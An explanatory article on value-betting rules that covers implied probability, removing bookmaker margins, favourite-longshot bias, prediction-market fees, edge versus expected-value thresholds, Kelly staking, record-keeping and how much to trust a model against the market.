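# Value-betting rules: comparing a model's probability with the price, and judging a short betting record

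## Odds, implied probability and expected value

Under a value-betting rule, someone bets on an event whenever a forecaster's probability for it exceeds the probability implied by the odds by more than a set threshold. Gamblers apply such rules to bookmakers' sports odds, traders to prediction-market prices, and economists simulate them on past results to test markets for mispricing. A single football match can illustrate the arithmetic, which is the same in each case.

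Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.30 on the home win, 3.40 on the draw and 3.30 on the away win. These are decimal odds, written *o*, which give the total a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake. A bettor who stakes 10 on the home team gets back 23 if it wins, a profit of 13, and otherwise loses the 10. The standard American quote of −110 means that the bettor risks 110 to win 100, which is 210/110, or 1.91, in decimal odds.

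The implied probability, *q*, is one divided by the decimal odds. For the home win it is 1/2.30, or 43.5%, so a bettor who won 43.5% of a long series of bets at 2.30 would break even. The draw comes to 29.4% and the away win to 30.3%. Exactly one of the three results must happen, so true probabilities would add up to 100%. The implied probabilities add up to 103.2%. The extra 3.2% is the margin, the bookmaker's charge, which is built into the odds.

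Bettors often use the name "vig" for two different measures of this charge. *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) separates them. At −110 on both sides of a bet, the implied probabilities exceed 100% by 4.8%, but a bookmaker with balanced liabilities keeps only 4.5% of the money staked. In the football match the figures are 3.2% and 3.1%. Margins vary between sports and bookmakers. *Not feeling the buzz* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2023) re-ran an earlier betting study on women's tennis matches with an average margin of 6.46%, about twice that of the football match.

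### Removing the margin

Removing the bookmaker's margin from an implied probability gives the fair probability, which is the market's estimate of the outcome's chances. The usual method, proportional scaling, divides each implied probability by the sum of all three. For the home win, 43.5% divided by 1.032 gives 42.1%, and the draw and away win come to 28.5% and 29.4%. This is correct if the bookmaker takes the same percentage on every outcome, but bookmakers often take more on the unlikely ones.

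Two other methods allow for this. Shin's method, from a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, assumes the bookmaker fears that some customers already know the result. An insider who backs a long outsider costs the bookmaker far more per unit staked than one who backs a favourite, so the bookmaker shortens the outsiders' odds most. The method finds the share of insider money that would account for the margin and uses it to calculate the probabilities. The cruder power method raises every implied probability to the same exponent, chosen so that the results sum to 100%. An exponent above 1 shrinks small probabilities by a larger proportion than big ones, so this method also reduces the outsiders' probabilities most.

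| Outcome | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Proportional scaling | Shin's method | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.30 | 43.5% | 42.1% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
| Draw | 3.40 | 29.4% | 28.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Away win | 3.30 | 30.3% | 29.4% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Sum | | 103.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters in a match this even, but it matters a lot when one side is a long outsider. In a tennis match with the favourite at 1.12 and the opponent at 7.00, the margin is 3.6%. Proportional scaling gives the outsider a 13.8% chance, Shin's method 12.5% and the power method 11.7%. A forecaster who puts that player at 13% is therefore below the market under proportional scaling but above it under the other two methods.

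*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared the methods on 90,014 football matches at five bookmakers. It scored each set of probabilities by log loss, a measure of forecast error where lower is better. At Bet365, proportional scaling scored 1.00372, Shin's method 1.00336 and the power method 1.00334. These differences are measurable over tens of thousands of matches but trivial in any one match. The paper also fitted an exponent to each bookmaker's odds, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 100%. An exponent of 1 would have supported proportional scaling, but the fitted values ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. Pinnacle's exponent would raise the probability of the home win above from 42.1% to 42.7%.

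Draws complicate this, because proportional scaling predicted about the right number of them at all five bookmakers, while the methods that correct for outsiders tended to predict too few. Goto and colleagues suspect that bookmakers add less margin to draws than to other unlikely results. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) also found, in ten seasons of Spain's La Liga, that proportional scaling gave draws higher probabilities than Shin's method did.

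There is also reason to doubt the insider-betting explanation behind Shin's method, even if the formula is useful. Whelan (2024) argues that the method's estimate of insider money tends to be positive in realistic cases where no insiders exist.

### Favourites and outsiders

These corrections address the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on outsiders lose more per unit staked than bets on favourites. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, sorted 453,765 football bets from 2005 to 2025 and 262,638 tennis bets from 2010 to 2025 into twenty groups by odds. In both sports the average payout fell as the odds lengthened, so scaled probabilities were too high for outsiders and too low for favourites.

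Whelan's explanation assumes a bookmaker with market power and customers who disagree, and it doesn't require insiders. Suppose the most optimistic customer overrates every outcome by six percentage points. For an outcome with a true chance of 80%, that is a small exaggeration, and the bookmaker can lower the odds only slightly before the customer stops betting. For a 10% chance, it exaggerates the probability by more than half, and the customer will accept very poor odds. In Whelan's formula, the expected payout per unit staked on an outcome with true probability *P* is √((1 − μ)*P* / (*P* + δ)), where δ is the over-optimism and μ a cost term. With δ at 0.06, which Whelan found to fit the football data well, and μ at 0.02, the average loss is 4.5% on the 80% chance, 6.5% on an even chance and 21.7% on the 10% chance.

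The margin in the odds is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss on a given bet. Whelan and Hegarty (2025), in *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets*, show that it understates the loss on a randomly picked bet whenever outsiders carry a larger margin than favourites. If the power method's probabilities for the tennis match above are right, backing the favourite at 1.12 loses 1.1% on average and backing the outsider at 7.00 loses 17.9%. A bettor who chose between them by coin toss would lose 9.5% on average, while the standard calculation gives 3.4%.

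The bias is not universal. Whelan found none in American bookmakers' odds on the winners of NBA basketball and Major League Baseball games, and suggests that bookmakers offer competitive odds on these sports because a steady flow of games keeps customers coming back. In football, the bias depends on the type of bet. Hegarty and Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, found a strong bias in home, draw and away odds, but efficient forecasts for the same matches in the Asian handicap market, where the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in goals. Handicap odds, where a bettor can get them, are therefore a useful check on a fair probability for an outsider.

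### Contract prices, spreads and fees

On a prediction market, the bettor buys a contract that pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The price in dollars is the implied probability, so a contract at 43.5 cents implies a probability of 43.5% and is equivalent to decimal odds of about 2.30. Instead of a bookmaker's margin, the bettor faces a gap between buying and selling prices, and usually a fee.

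*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, the largest federally licensed prediction market in the United States. On May 7, 2025, a trader could buy a Yes contract on April's US consumer price inflation coming in above 0.3% for 32 cents, or the matching No contract for 72 cents. Buying both would have cost 104 cents and guaranteed a payout of one dollar. The 32 cents is the ask, the lowest price at which anyone was offering to sell Yes. The bid, the highest price anyone was offering to pay for Yes, was 28 cents, because offering to buy Yes at 28 cents is equivalent to offering to sell No at 72. Kalshi's page displayed 28% because the last trade was at 28 cents. Only about 34 dollars' worth was on offer at 32 cents, and anyone who wanted more had to pay 33.

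In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, up to April 2025, Kalshi charged the taker, the trader who accepts a waiting offer, a fee of 0.07 × *q* × (1 − *q*) per contract. On a 33-cent contract the fee is 1.5 cents, so the buyer pays 34.5 cents in total and needs the event to happen 34.5% of the time to break even, well above the 28% shown on the screen. A maker, who posts an offer and waits, can get a better price but may never find a counterparty. Kalshi's *Fees* page now also lists maker fees in some markets.

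Its rival Polymarket uses the same formula with different rates. According to Polymarket's *Fees* page, takers pay 0.05 × *q* × (1 − *q*) in sports markets and makers pay nothing. If the home win in the football match were priced there at 43 cents, the fee would add 1.2 cents, for a total cost of 44.2 cents, equivalent to odds of 2.26.

Variable fees on Kalshi and Polymarket take a larger share of the stake on outsiders than on favourites. Per dollar staked, the fee is the rate times (1 − *q*), so a sports contract on Polymarket costs an extra 4.75% at 5 cents and an extra 0.25% at 95 cents. InGame (2026), a trade outlet, describes Kalshi's variable fees as rewarding contracts near 0 or 100, which is true in cents per contract but misleading for anyone who buys outsiders. Flat fees take an even larger share at low prices. InGame reports that the broker Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract,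 which is 40% of the stake on a 5-cent contract.

Bürgi and colleagues studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The return averaged about −20% across contracts, a third of which cost 10 cents or less. Traders as a group lost only the fees, because the two sides of a trade together put up exactly the dollar that the winner collects.

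The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades up to March 2026, leaving fees out of the returns. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, though the range of uncertainty included a small gain. The loss was 6.3% with each contract weighted equally, and it became a gain of 4.1% when related contracts were first grouped by event. The bias held up in politics and crypto but not in sports, where cheap contracts showed gains that were too uncertain to rely on. A bettor who marks down outsiders at a bookmaker has no good reason to do the same with Polymarket's sports contracts.

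### The model probability and expected value

A value-betting rule compares the price with the model probability, *p*, which is the forecaster's own probability for the outcome and can come from any source. A person or a language model may simply name a number after reading the team news. A more formal method is a rating system such as Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player rated *R*<sub>A</sub> has an expected score against one rated *R*<sub>B</sub> of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>). A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and after each game the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. When Elo is used for football, a draw counts as half a win, so the forecaster needs a further step to turn the expected score into separate probabilities for a win and a draw.

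Statistical models can also take the odds as an input. The tennis model that Clegg and Cartlidge re-ran starts with the implied probability and makes a small correction for the gap in the players' rankings and recent traffic to their Wikipedia pages. For a player with an implied probability of 50%, the same ranking as the opponent and no unusual traffic, it returns 47.0%, a reduction that mostly removes the margin. Doubling that player's page views adds about 0.6 percentage points.

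Bookmakers' odds are hard to outpredict with a model that ignores them. Whelan built Elo ratings from three decades of European football results. The ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match outcomes, compared with 12.1% for the odds, and adding the ratings to the odds raised the share explained by only 0.03 percentage points.

Suppose a model gives the home team a 48% chance. The expected value of a bet is the average profit per unit staked. The bettor gains *o* − 1 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value is *p* × *o* − 1. At odds of 2.30, that is 0.48 × 2.30 − 1 = 0.104, or +10.4%. Through the Polymarket contract at 44.2 cents, fee included, it is +8.5%. Both figures hold only if 48% is right. If the true chance is the market's 42.1%, the bet at 2.30 loses 3.1% on average.

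## Writing the threshold rule

The basic rule is to bet on an outcome if *p* − *q* is greater than the threshold *t*. In the football match, the model probability of a home win (*p*) is 48% and the implied probability at odds of 2.30 (*q*) is 43.5%, so the edge is 4.5 percentage points. The bet qualifies with a threshold of 4 points but not with one of 5.

It is often easier to work out the lowest acceptable odds, 1/(*p* − *t*), before looking at any prices. With *p* at 48% and *t* at 5 points, that is 1/0.43, or 2.33. The bettor can then compare every quote for the match with one number.

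The simplest rule sets the threshold at zero, which means betting on every outcome whose predicted probability exceeds the probability implied by the price. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) tested this rule with one-unit bets. According to the paper, such bets are sure to offer value only if the prediction equals the true probability, which never happens in practice. A threshold above zero leaves some room for error in the prediction.

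### The price to subtract

At a threshold of 5 points, the decision to bet on the home win depends on which market probability the bettor subtracts from the model's. The difference is 4.5 points if the bettor uses the probability implied by the offered odds, so there is no bet. Using the fair probability of 42.1% raises it to 5.9 points, which passes the threshold.

Profit depends on the price paid, and the break-even rate at 2.30 is 43.5% whatever the fair probability is. A forecaster who gives the home team 43% is above the market's fair estimate but still loses 1.1% on average at these odds, even if 43% is exactly right. A larger margin makes this worse. At the 6.46% margin of the women's tennis matches described earlier, a bookmaker would offer about 1.88 on each of two equal players. Someone who gives one of them a 53% chance is 3 points above the fair probability but still has an expected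 loss of 0.4%.

Another advantage of the edge is that it doesn't depend on how the bettor removes the margin. The three methods differ by about two points on the tennis outsider at 7.00, but the break-even rate at those odds is 14.3% with all three. The gap to the fair price is still worth recording because it measures how far the forecaster disagrees with the market.

The rule should subtract the implied probability of the price the bettor can get. If a second bookmaker offers 2.36 on the home win, the implied probability is 42.4%, the edge is 5.6 points, and the 5-point rule produces a bet after all. On Polymarket, a 43-cent contract appears to offer an edge of 5 points, but the fee raises the cost to 44.2 cents and cuts the edge to 3.8. Constantinou (2020), in *Asian Handicap football betting with Rating-based Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, tested the same rule on bookmakers' average odds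 and on the best available odds, and found it much easier to profit at the best odds.

A margin can also be included in *p*. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) estimated the probability of each outcome as one divided by the average odds at up to 32 bookmakers, without building a football model. They bet when the best odds exceeded 1/(*p* − 0.05), which is a 5-point rule written as the lowest acceptable odds. If the average odds on a home win are 2.20, *p* is 45.5% and the bettor needs odds above 2.47.

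The average odds still contain the bookmakers' margin, however, so this *p* is too high. Kaunitz and colleagues fitted a line to the results of 479,440 matches and estimated the true chance of a home win as 1.003 × *p* − 0.034. At average odds of 2.20, that gives 42.2%, while the break-even rate at odds of 2.47 is 40.5%. The real edge is therefore about 1.7 points, and the other 3.3 points of the nominal 5-point edge only make up for the margin.

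Bets that can be refunded need a further adjustment. In Asian handicap betting, if a team with a one-goal head start loses by exactly one goal, the bookmaker returns the stake. For these bets, the *p* in the rule should be the chance of winning given that the bet is not refunded, as in Constantinou's model of whole-goal handicaps. If a bet has a 40% chance of winning, a 25% chance of a refund and a 35% chance of losing, *p* is 40/75, or 53.3%. At odds of 1.95, the edge is 2.1 points.

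### Difference or ratio

A bettor can set the threshold on expected value instead of the edge. Since the odds are 1/*q*, the expected value *p* × *o* − 1 is the same as *p*/*q* − 1, or (*p* − *q*)/*q*. It is the edge divided by the price, so one edge can correspond to very different expected values:

| Implied probability | Decimal odds | Model probability | Edge | Expected value | Kelly stake | Edge needed for an expected value of 10% |
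|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 85% | 5 points | 6.25% | 25% | 8 points |
| 50% | 2.00 | 55% | 5 points | 10% | 10% | 5 points |
| 10% | 10.00 | 15% | 5 points | 50% | 5.6% | 1 point |

The home win at 2.30 has an edge of 4.5 points and an expected value of 10.4%. A bettor who requires an expected value of 10% takes the bet, while one who requires an edge of 5 points doesn't. If the two thresholds agree at even odds, the one on expected value lets in more outsiders and fewer favourites than the one on the edge.

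The main argument for expected value is that it measures profit per unit staked, which is what the bettor wants. It has the same units as the return on investment, so the bettor can compare them directly. A rule based on the edge treats the bets in the first and last rows of the table as equally good, although the outsider would earn eight times as much per unit staked if the model were right.

The argument for using the edge is that the model is often wrong, and long odds magnify its errors. Under a 10% expected-value rule, an outsider at 10.00 needs a model probability of only 11%, so an overestimate of one point can make a worthless bet look good. At odds of 1.25, the overestimate would have to be 8 points. A threshold on the edge requires the same margin in points at every price. This is too strict for very unlikely outcomes, because a model that was wrong by several points there would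 be useless, but it excludes most of the outsiders that look like good bets only because of model error.

Some published rules had trouble with underdogs. *Beating the House* (2019) used a threshold on expected value, zero by default, to choose bets on the winner of a game. Its model was unreliable in mismatches, where the long payouts on underdogs produced high expected values, so the paper also restricted betting to a range of win probabilities. In *Generalised Joint Regression for Count Data* (2019), a model of the 2018 football World Cup favoured a bet on South Korea to beat Germany at average odds of 19.52. At those odds, an edge of half a percentage point in probability gives an expected value of about 10%. South Korea won, and the profit would have covered the losses on 18 bets of the same size. The paper warns that its simulated returns depend heavily on single matches.

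Constantinou's Asian handicap study uses a rule based on the edge. The threshold θ is the minimum difference, in percentage points, between the model's probability and one divided by the odds. If θ is 1, a model probability of 51% at odds of 2.00 is just enough for a bet. penaltyblog, a Python package for football analysis, works the same way. According to penaltyblog's *Identifying Value Bets*, the function that checks a bet has a setting called `min_edge_threshold`, which defaults to zero. In the documentation's example, a 50% chance at odds of 2.50 gives an edge of 10 points and an expected value of 25%. The software takes whatever odds the user enters, so anyone using it for prediction markets has to include the fee when converting the price to odds.

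The ratio form goes back at least to Dixon and Coles (1997), whose *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market* tested a goal-scoring model against bookmakers' odds from 1995–96. *A statistical development of fixed odds betting rules in soccer*, by Milliner, White and Webber, describes a rule of this kind. It divides the model probability by the bookmaker's probability after proportional scaling, and bets if the ratio exceeds a chosen constant. Because the denominator is the fair probability, the ratio overstates the expected value. Dividing the ratio by one plus the margin and subtracting one gives the expected value. For the home win, the ratio is 48/42.1, or 1.14, and 1.14/1.032 − 1 gives the 10.4% again. Milliner and colleagues put the usual margin in British football odds at about 10% in 2007, and at that margin a ratio of 1.10 only breaks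 even.

They also suspected that ratio rules bet too often on long outsiders against clear favourites, and tried adding an upper limit on the ratio. In their sample of 194 matches, the most profitable limit was the largest ratio that occurred, so it excluded nothing. A direct cap on the odds is simpler. In *An Investigation of Sports Betting Selection and Sizing*, a 2023 student project at the University of Pennsylvania, Beggy, Kim and colleagues ignored all odds above 4.00 because bets on bigger underdogs made the bankroll swing too much. A bettor can also require both a minimum edge and a minimum expected value, which screens bets on both outsiders and short-priced favourites.

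Two outcomes of the same match can both pass the threshold, so the rule needs to cover that case. The edges on all outcomes add up to minus the margin, or −3.2 points in the football match, so at least one must be negative. But the edges on the home and away wins could both be positive if the model gives a draw a very low probability. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* tested a rule that bets one unit on only the outcome with the highest expected return.

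### Flat stakes and Kelly stakes

A bettor who uses flat stakes puts the same amount on every bet, so the return on investment is the simple average of the returns on the individual bets. This makes a record easy to read. Constantinou's standard simulation used one-unit stakes.

The Kelly stake is the fraction of the bankroll that maximises long-run growth if *p* is right. It comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which considered a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication channel and reinvests the winnings. Gains and losses multiply when the bettor always stakes a share of the current bankroll, so the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of the bankroll, *p* × log(1 + *f*(*o* − 1)) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share staked. The best *f* is (*p* × *o* − 1)/(*o* − 1). Dividing the top and bottom by *o* gives a simpler form:

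*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

The Kelly stake on the home win is 4.5/56.5, or 8.0% of the bankroll, so a bettor with a bankroll of 1,000 would stake 80. Expected value is the edge divided by the price, while the Kelly stake is the edge divided by one minus the price, which is why the favourite in the table has the lowest expected value and the largest stake.

Kelly stakes make a record harder to compare with others, because a few large bets on favourites can dominate the total. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) dealt with this by multiplying every Kelly stake by a constant that made the average stake one unit. The constant depends on the full set of bets, so the method works for analysing a finished record but not for placing bets.

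The bigger problem with the Kelly stake is that it assumes *p* is known. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives an approximation for bets at even odds on outcomes close to 50%. If the true chance is 0.5 + δ and the bettor stakes a fraction *a* of the bankroll, the growth rate per bet is about 2*a*δ − *a*²/2. With a true chance of 52%, the best stake is 4% of the bankroll, which gives growth of 0.08% per bet. A bettor who stakes half of that still gets 0.06%. A bettor who believes the chance is 54% stakes 8% and gets no growth. Anyone who overestimates it further loses money in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

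*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bettor who finds a good bet but stakes too much on it. A biased coin lands tails 40% of the time. The bookmaker estimates the chance at 35% and offers odds of 2.71, while the bettor estimates it at 45%. A bet on tails has an expected value of about 8%, but the bettor calculates 22%. The Kelly formula gives a stake of 12.9% of the bankroll with the bettor's probability and 5% with the true one. Staking 12.9% shrinks the bankroll by 0.3% per bet in the long run, while staking half that grows it by 0.19%, close to the best possible 0.21%.

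Uhrín and colleagues tested staking methods on 2,700 horse races, 16,000 basketball games and 32,000 football matches. In basketball and football, where the models were less accurate than the bookmaker, full Kelly stakes reduced the bankroll to below 0.01% of its starting size in every one of 1,000 simulated runs. Staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, chosen on a separate set of games, avoided this in every run, and the median bankroll grew to 2.4 times its starting size in basketball and 10 times in football. In horse racing, where the model was slightly better than the market, the median bankroll grew to 4.1 times its starting size with full Kelly and 3.4 times with the fraction. The researchers also call flat betting inferior to these methods, but their experiments assumed that bettors reinvest their winnings and did not include a constant stake in money.

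Beggy and colleagues got a similar result when they applied a 5-point rule like that of Kaunitz and colleagues to the top five European football leagues. Full Kelly once staked 90% of the bankroll on a single match and lost. A stake that large requires *p* above 90% and one bookmaker's odds far out of line, for instance 1.25 against an average of 1.02, and such prices are often mistakes. Neither capping stakes at 20% nor using half Kelly prevented ruin, but quarter Kelly turned 10,000 dollars into about 50,000 over 10,275 bets. The margin left in *p* probably explains much of this. If a nominal edge of 5 points was really about 1.7, full Kelly staked roughly three times the right amount, half Kelly one and a half times, and quarter Kelly slightly too little.

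Half Kelly is popular among gamblers. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, names the horse-racing bettor Benter and the mathematician Thorp among those who have used a fraction of Kelly successfully. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, found that when probabilities are uncertain, betting less than the standard formula recommends gave better results in simulations and on tennis betting data. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, also arrived at smaller fractions, and note that bettors often overestimate *p*.

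Staking a fraction of Kelly is the same as moving *p* towards the price and then staking the full amount. Half Kelly on the home win is 4.0% of the bankroll. The average of the model's 48% and the implied 43.5% is 45.7%, and full Kelly at 45.7% is also 4.0%. If the bettor averages the model with the fair probability of 42.1%, the result is 45.1% and the stake falls to 2.8%. Using the fair probability makes more sense for someone who thinks the market's estimate is as good as the model's, because 43.5% includes the bookmaker's charge.

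In *never go full kelly*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a bettor whose probabilities are calibrated (events given 70% happen 70% of the time) should stake the full Kelly amount rather than reduce it for uncertainty, because the probability already includes that uncertainty. Another replied that someone who always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still should not bet. The second point matters more for a threshold rule, because the rule selects only outcomes where the model's probability is well above the price, and those are the cases where its probability is most likely to be too high. A model can be calibrated over a whole season of matches and still be overconfident on the bets the rule selects.

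How far to cut the stake depends on how large the errors are. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on investment systems, gives a formula for the case where true edges and estimation errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero. If the true edges have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors one of τ, the right fraction of the full Kelly stake is *s*²/(*s*² + τ²). This is one half when both are 2 points, and one fifth when τ is 4 points and *s* is still 2. Few bettors know either number well, but the formula shows that half Kelly is too large a stake when a model's errors are typically larger than the true edges. A bettor who has already moved *p* towards the market to allow for these errors should not cut the stake again for the same reason.

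Several matches often start at the same time, and separate Kelly stakes can add up to more than the whole bankroll. Five bets like the one on the favourite in the table would need 125% of it. Uhrín and colleagues calculated the stakes for ten parallel matches together, which requires optimisation software. A fixed cap on the total amount at risk is cruder but easier to apply.

### What to fix and log before the first bet

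The bettor should write the rule down before placing any bets, in enough detail that another person could apply it and get the same list of bets. The rule should state the threshold, the staking plan, the source of *p*, the leagues or markets covered, the bookmakers, any limit on the odds, and when the bettor checks prices. Kaunitz and colleagues searched continuously from five hours to one hour before kick-off and allowed one bet per match. A bettor who looked once, at noon, would have found different and probably fewer bets under the same 5-point rule. If the forecaster is a person or a language model, the bettor should record *p* before anyone looks up the price, since the odds can easily sway the estimate.

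Each entry then needs the time, *p*, the odds shown, the odds obtained, the stake requested, the stake accepted, the closing price and the result. The closing price is useful as evidence of skill and can be hard to recover later. On a prediction market, the log also needs the fee and the average price over the whole order, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers first.

The invented entries below follow a 4-point rule with flat stakes of 20:

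| Bet | Time | *p* | Odds shown | Odds obtained | Edge at odds obtained | Stake requested | Stake accepted | Closing odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win, match A | 13:05 | 48% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.5 points | 20 | 20 | 2.22 | Lost |
| Away win, match B | 13:20 | 36% | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.7 points | None | None | 2.95 | Won |
| Home win, match C | 13:40 | 55% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.0 points | 20 | 4 | 1.93 | Won |

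In match B the odds fell before the bettor could act, so the bet no longer passed the threshold. In match C the bookmaker accepted only part of the stake. The bettor lost 16 overall. A simulation using the odds shown and full stakes would have given a profit of 44 from the same three matches.

When Kaunitz and colleagues checked the bookmakers' sites, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed. Nobody was available to place bets around the clock, and they made roughly a tenth as many bets as their simulation had over a similar period. After a few months, bookmakers began to refuse their $50 bets or limit them, in one case to $1.25.

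Missing bets do little harm if they are a random sample. Kaunitz and colleagues' simulation stayed profitable when they deleted 30% of the matches at random. But they doubted that bookmakers refused bets at random, and a bookmaker has an incentive to refuse bets it expects to lose. The log should therefore include every bet that passed the threshold at the odds shown, along with its result and, if the bettor did not place it, the reason. Someone judging the record can then compare the bets placed with the bets missed.

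## How high to set the threshold

Bets chosen by a value-betting rule will usually return less than their recorded edges, even if the model is right on average, because the rule tends to select outcomes whose chances the model has overestimated. The outcomes it has underestimated mostly fail the threshold, so their errors do little to offset the overestimates.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Optimizer's curse*, a wiki page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest example. Someone must choose among three options that are all worth exactly zero, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average and gains nothing. The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values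 differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

Betting is much closer to the first case. In an efficient market nearly every bet has about the same true value, a little below zero, while a model's errors can be several points. The bettor also chooses from hundreds of outcomes. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's remedy was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards a value that was plausible beforehand. For a bettor, the natural choice for that value is the fair probability.

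### How much of the gap is real

Suppose the errors in the fair probability and the model probability are unrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 percentage points. The right weighted average of the two probabilities is more accurate than either one, because the errors partly cancel. If the weight on the model is *w*, the average squared error is 16*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)², which is smallest when *w* is 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. In general, if the standard deviation of the error is *a* for the fair probability and *b* for the model, the best weight on the model is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

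The best estimate therefore moves only a fifth of the way from the fair probability to the model's, so a 5-point gap between them raises the estimate by 1 point. Suppose the fair probability is 50%, the model gives 55%, and the bettor has to pay 52%. According to the model, the edge over the price is 3 points and the expected value is 5.8%. But the best estimate is 51%, so the bet loses 1.9% of the stake on average. To justify paying 2 points above the fair price, the model's probability must be more than 10 points above the fair one, which means an edge of more than 8 points over the price.

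The next table applies different thresholds to this model, assuming normally distributed errors and a price always 2 points above fair:

| Threshold on the edge | Bets per 10,000 outcomes | Average stated edge | Average true edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,274 | 2.9 points | −1.0 points |
| 5 points | 588 | 6.9 points | −0.2 points |
| 8 points | 127 | 9.6 points | +0.3 points |
| 12 points | 9 | 13.2 points | +1.0 points |

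A bettor with a 5-point threshold would log an average edge of almost 7 points but lose money. A threshold of 8 points gives the largest total profit because it includes every bet with a positive true edge and no others. A threshold of 12 points gives about three times as much profit per bet, but on so few bets that the total profit is less than a quarter as large.

The right threshold also depends on the price. In the football match from the first section, the fair probability of a home win is 42.1% and the model's is 48%. Giving the model a 20% weight produces a blended probability of 43.3%, just under the 43.5% needed to break even at 2.30, so the bet's expected value is −0.4% rather than the stated 10.4%. At the second bookmaker's price of 2.36, the same blended probability gives an expected value of +2.2%. The edge required is about 5.4 points at 2.30 but only 1 point at 2.36, so a single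 fixed threshold will be too strict at good prices and too loose at bad ones.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and the most doubtful one is that the model's errors are unrelated to the market's. A model and a market that use the same ratings and team news will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the best weight on the model falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the gap needed to justify a price 2 points above fair rises from 10 points to 16. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero. A model that copied the market's probabilities and added random noise would have that correlation, and its gaps from the market would contain no information.

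The bettor also has to know how large the model's errors are. If its typical error is 6 points instead of 4, its weight is 10% and the required gap is 20 points. Model builders have an incentive to underestimate their models' errors.

The formula assumes that both probabilities are right on average, so it does not account for bias. A model that overrates every home team by 3 percentage points still adds 0.6 points to each home team's blended probability at a weight of 20%. The fair probability may be biased too, especially for outsiders, where the methods of removing the margin disagree. An error of 4 points is also much larger relative to a true chance of 3% than to one of 50%, so a bettor who backs outsiders should blend on a logarithmic scale.

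### Blending the model with the market

Nobody observes true probabilities, so the bettor has to estimate the weight from past results. One way is to record the fair probability, the model probability and the result (1 or 0) for every past outcome, then fit a line that predicts the result minus the fair probability from the gap. The slope of the line is the estimated weight. With errors of 2 and 4 points and outcomes near 50%, the bettor needs about 12,500 results before the estimate is typically within 0.1 of the right weight.

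Mixing the odds into a model can turn a good bet into a bad one if the margin has been removed from the odds, because the average of *p* and the fair probability can fall below the price. This can't happen if the odds still contain the margin, since any average of *p* and *q* is above *q* whenever *p* is. Half Kelly averages *p* with *q*, so it makes a bad bet smaller but never cancels it. Data Golf, a golf forecasting site, describes how its staff had assumed that mixing in the odds could never turn a good bet into a bad one before they adopted this method.

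Data Golf gives the example of a bet on an underdog to beat another golfer, where the bookmaker's fair probability is about 37% and the price implies 40%. If past results favour equal weights on model and market, the model must give the underdog at least 43%, because the average of 37% and 43% is 40%. Data Golf describes this as a gap of 16% to overcome an 8% margin. Both percentages are relative to the 37% fair probability, so the gap is 6 percentage points. With only 5% weight on a model based on golfers' past results at the course, the blended probability is 39%, below the 40% needed, although the bet looked like great value using the model's probability alone.

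The site also argues that a model can be profitable without being more accurate than the bookmaker. Suppose the bookmaker's odds reflect long-term form but ignore course history. A model that uses only course history will forecast worse than a slightly inferior copy of the bookmaker's model, but it will make better bets because it uses information the odds lack. The formula above gives a model twice as inaccurate as the market a 20% weight if its errors are independent. That condition is hard to meet in practice. When Whelan added Elo ratings to football odds, the ratings explained almost none of the remaining variation in results.

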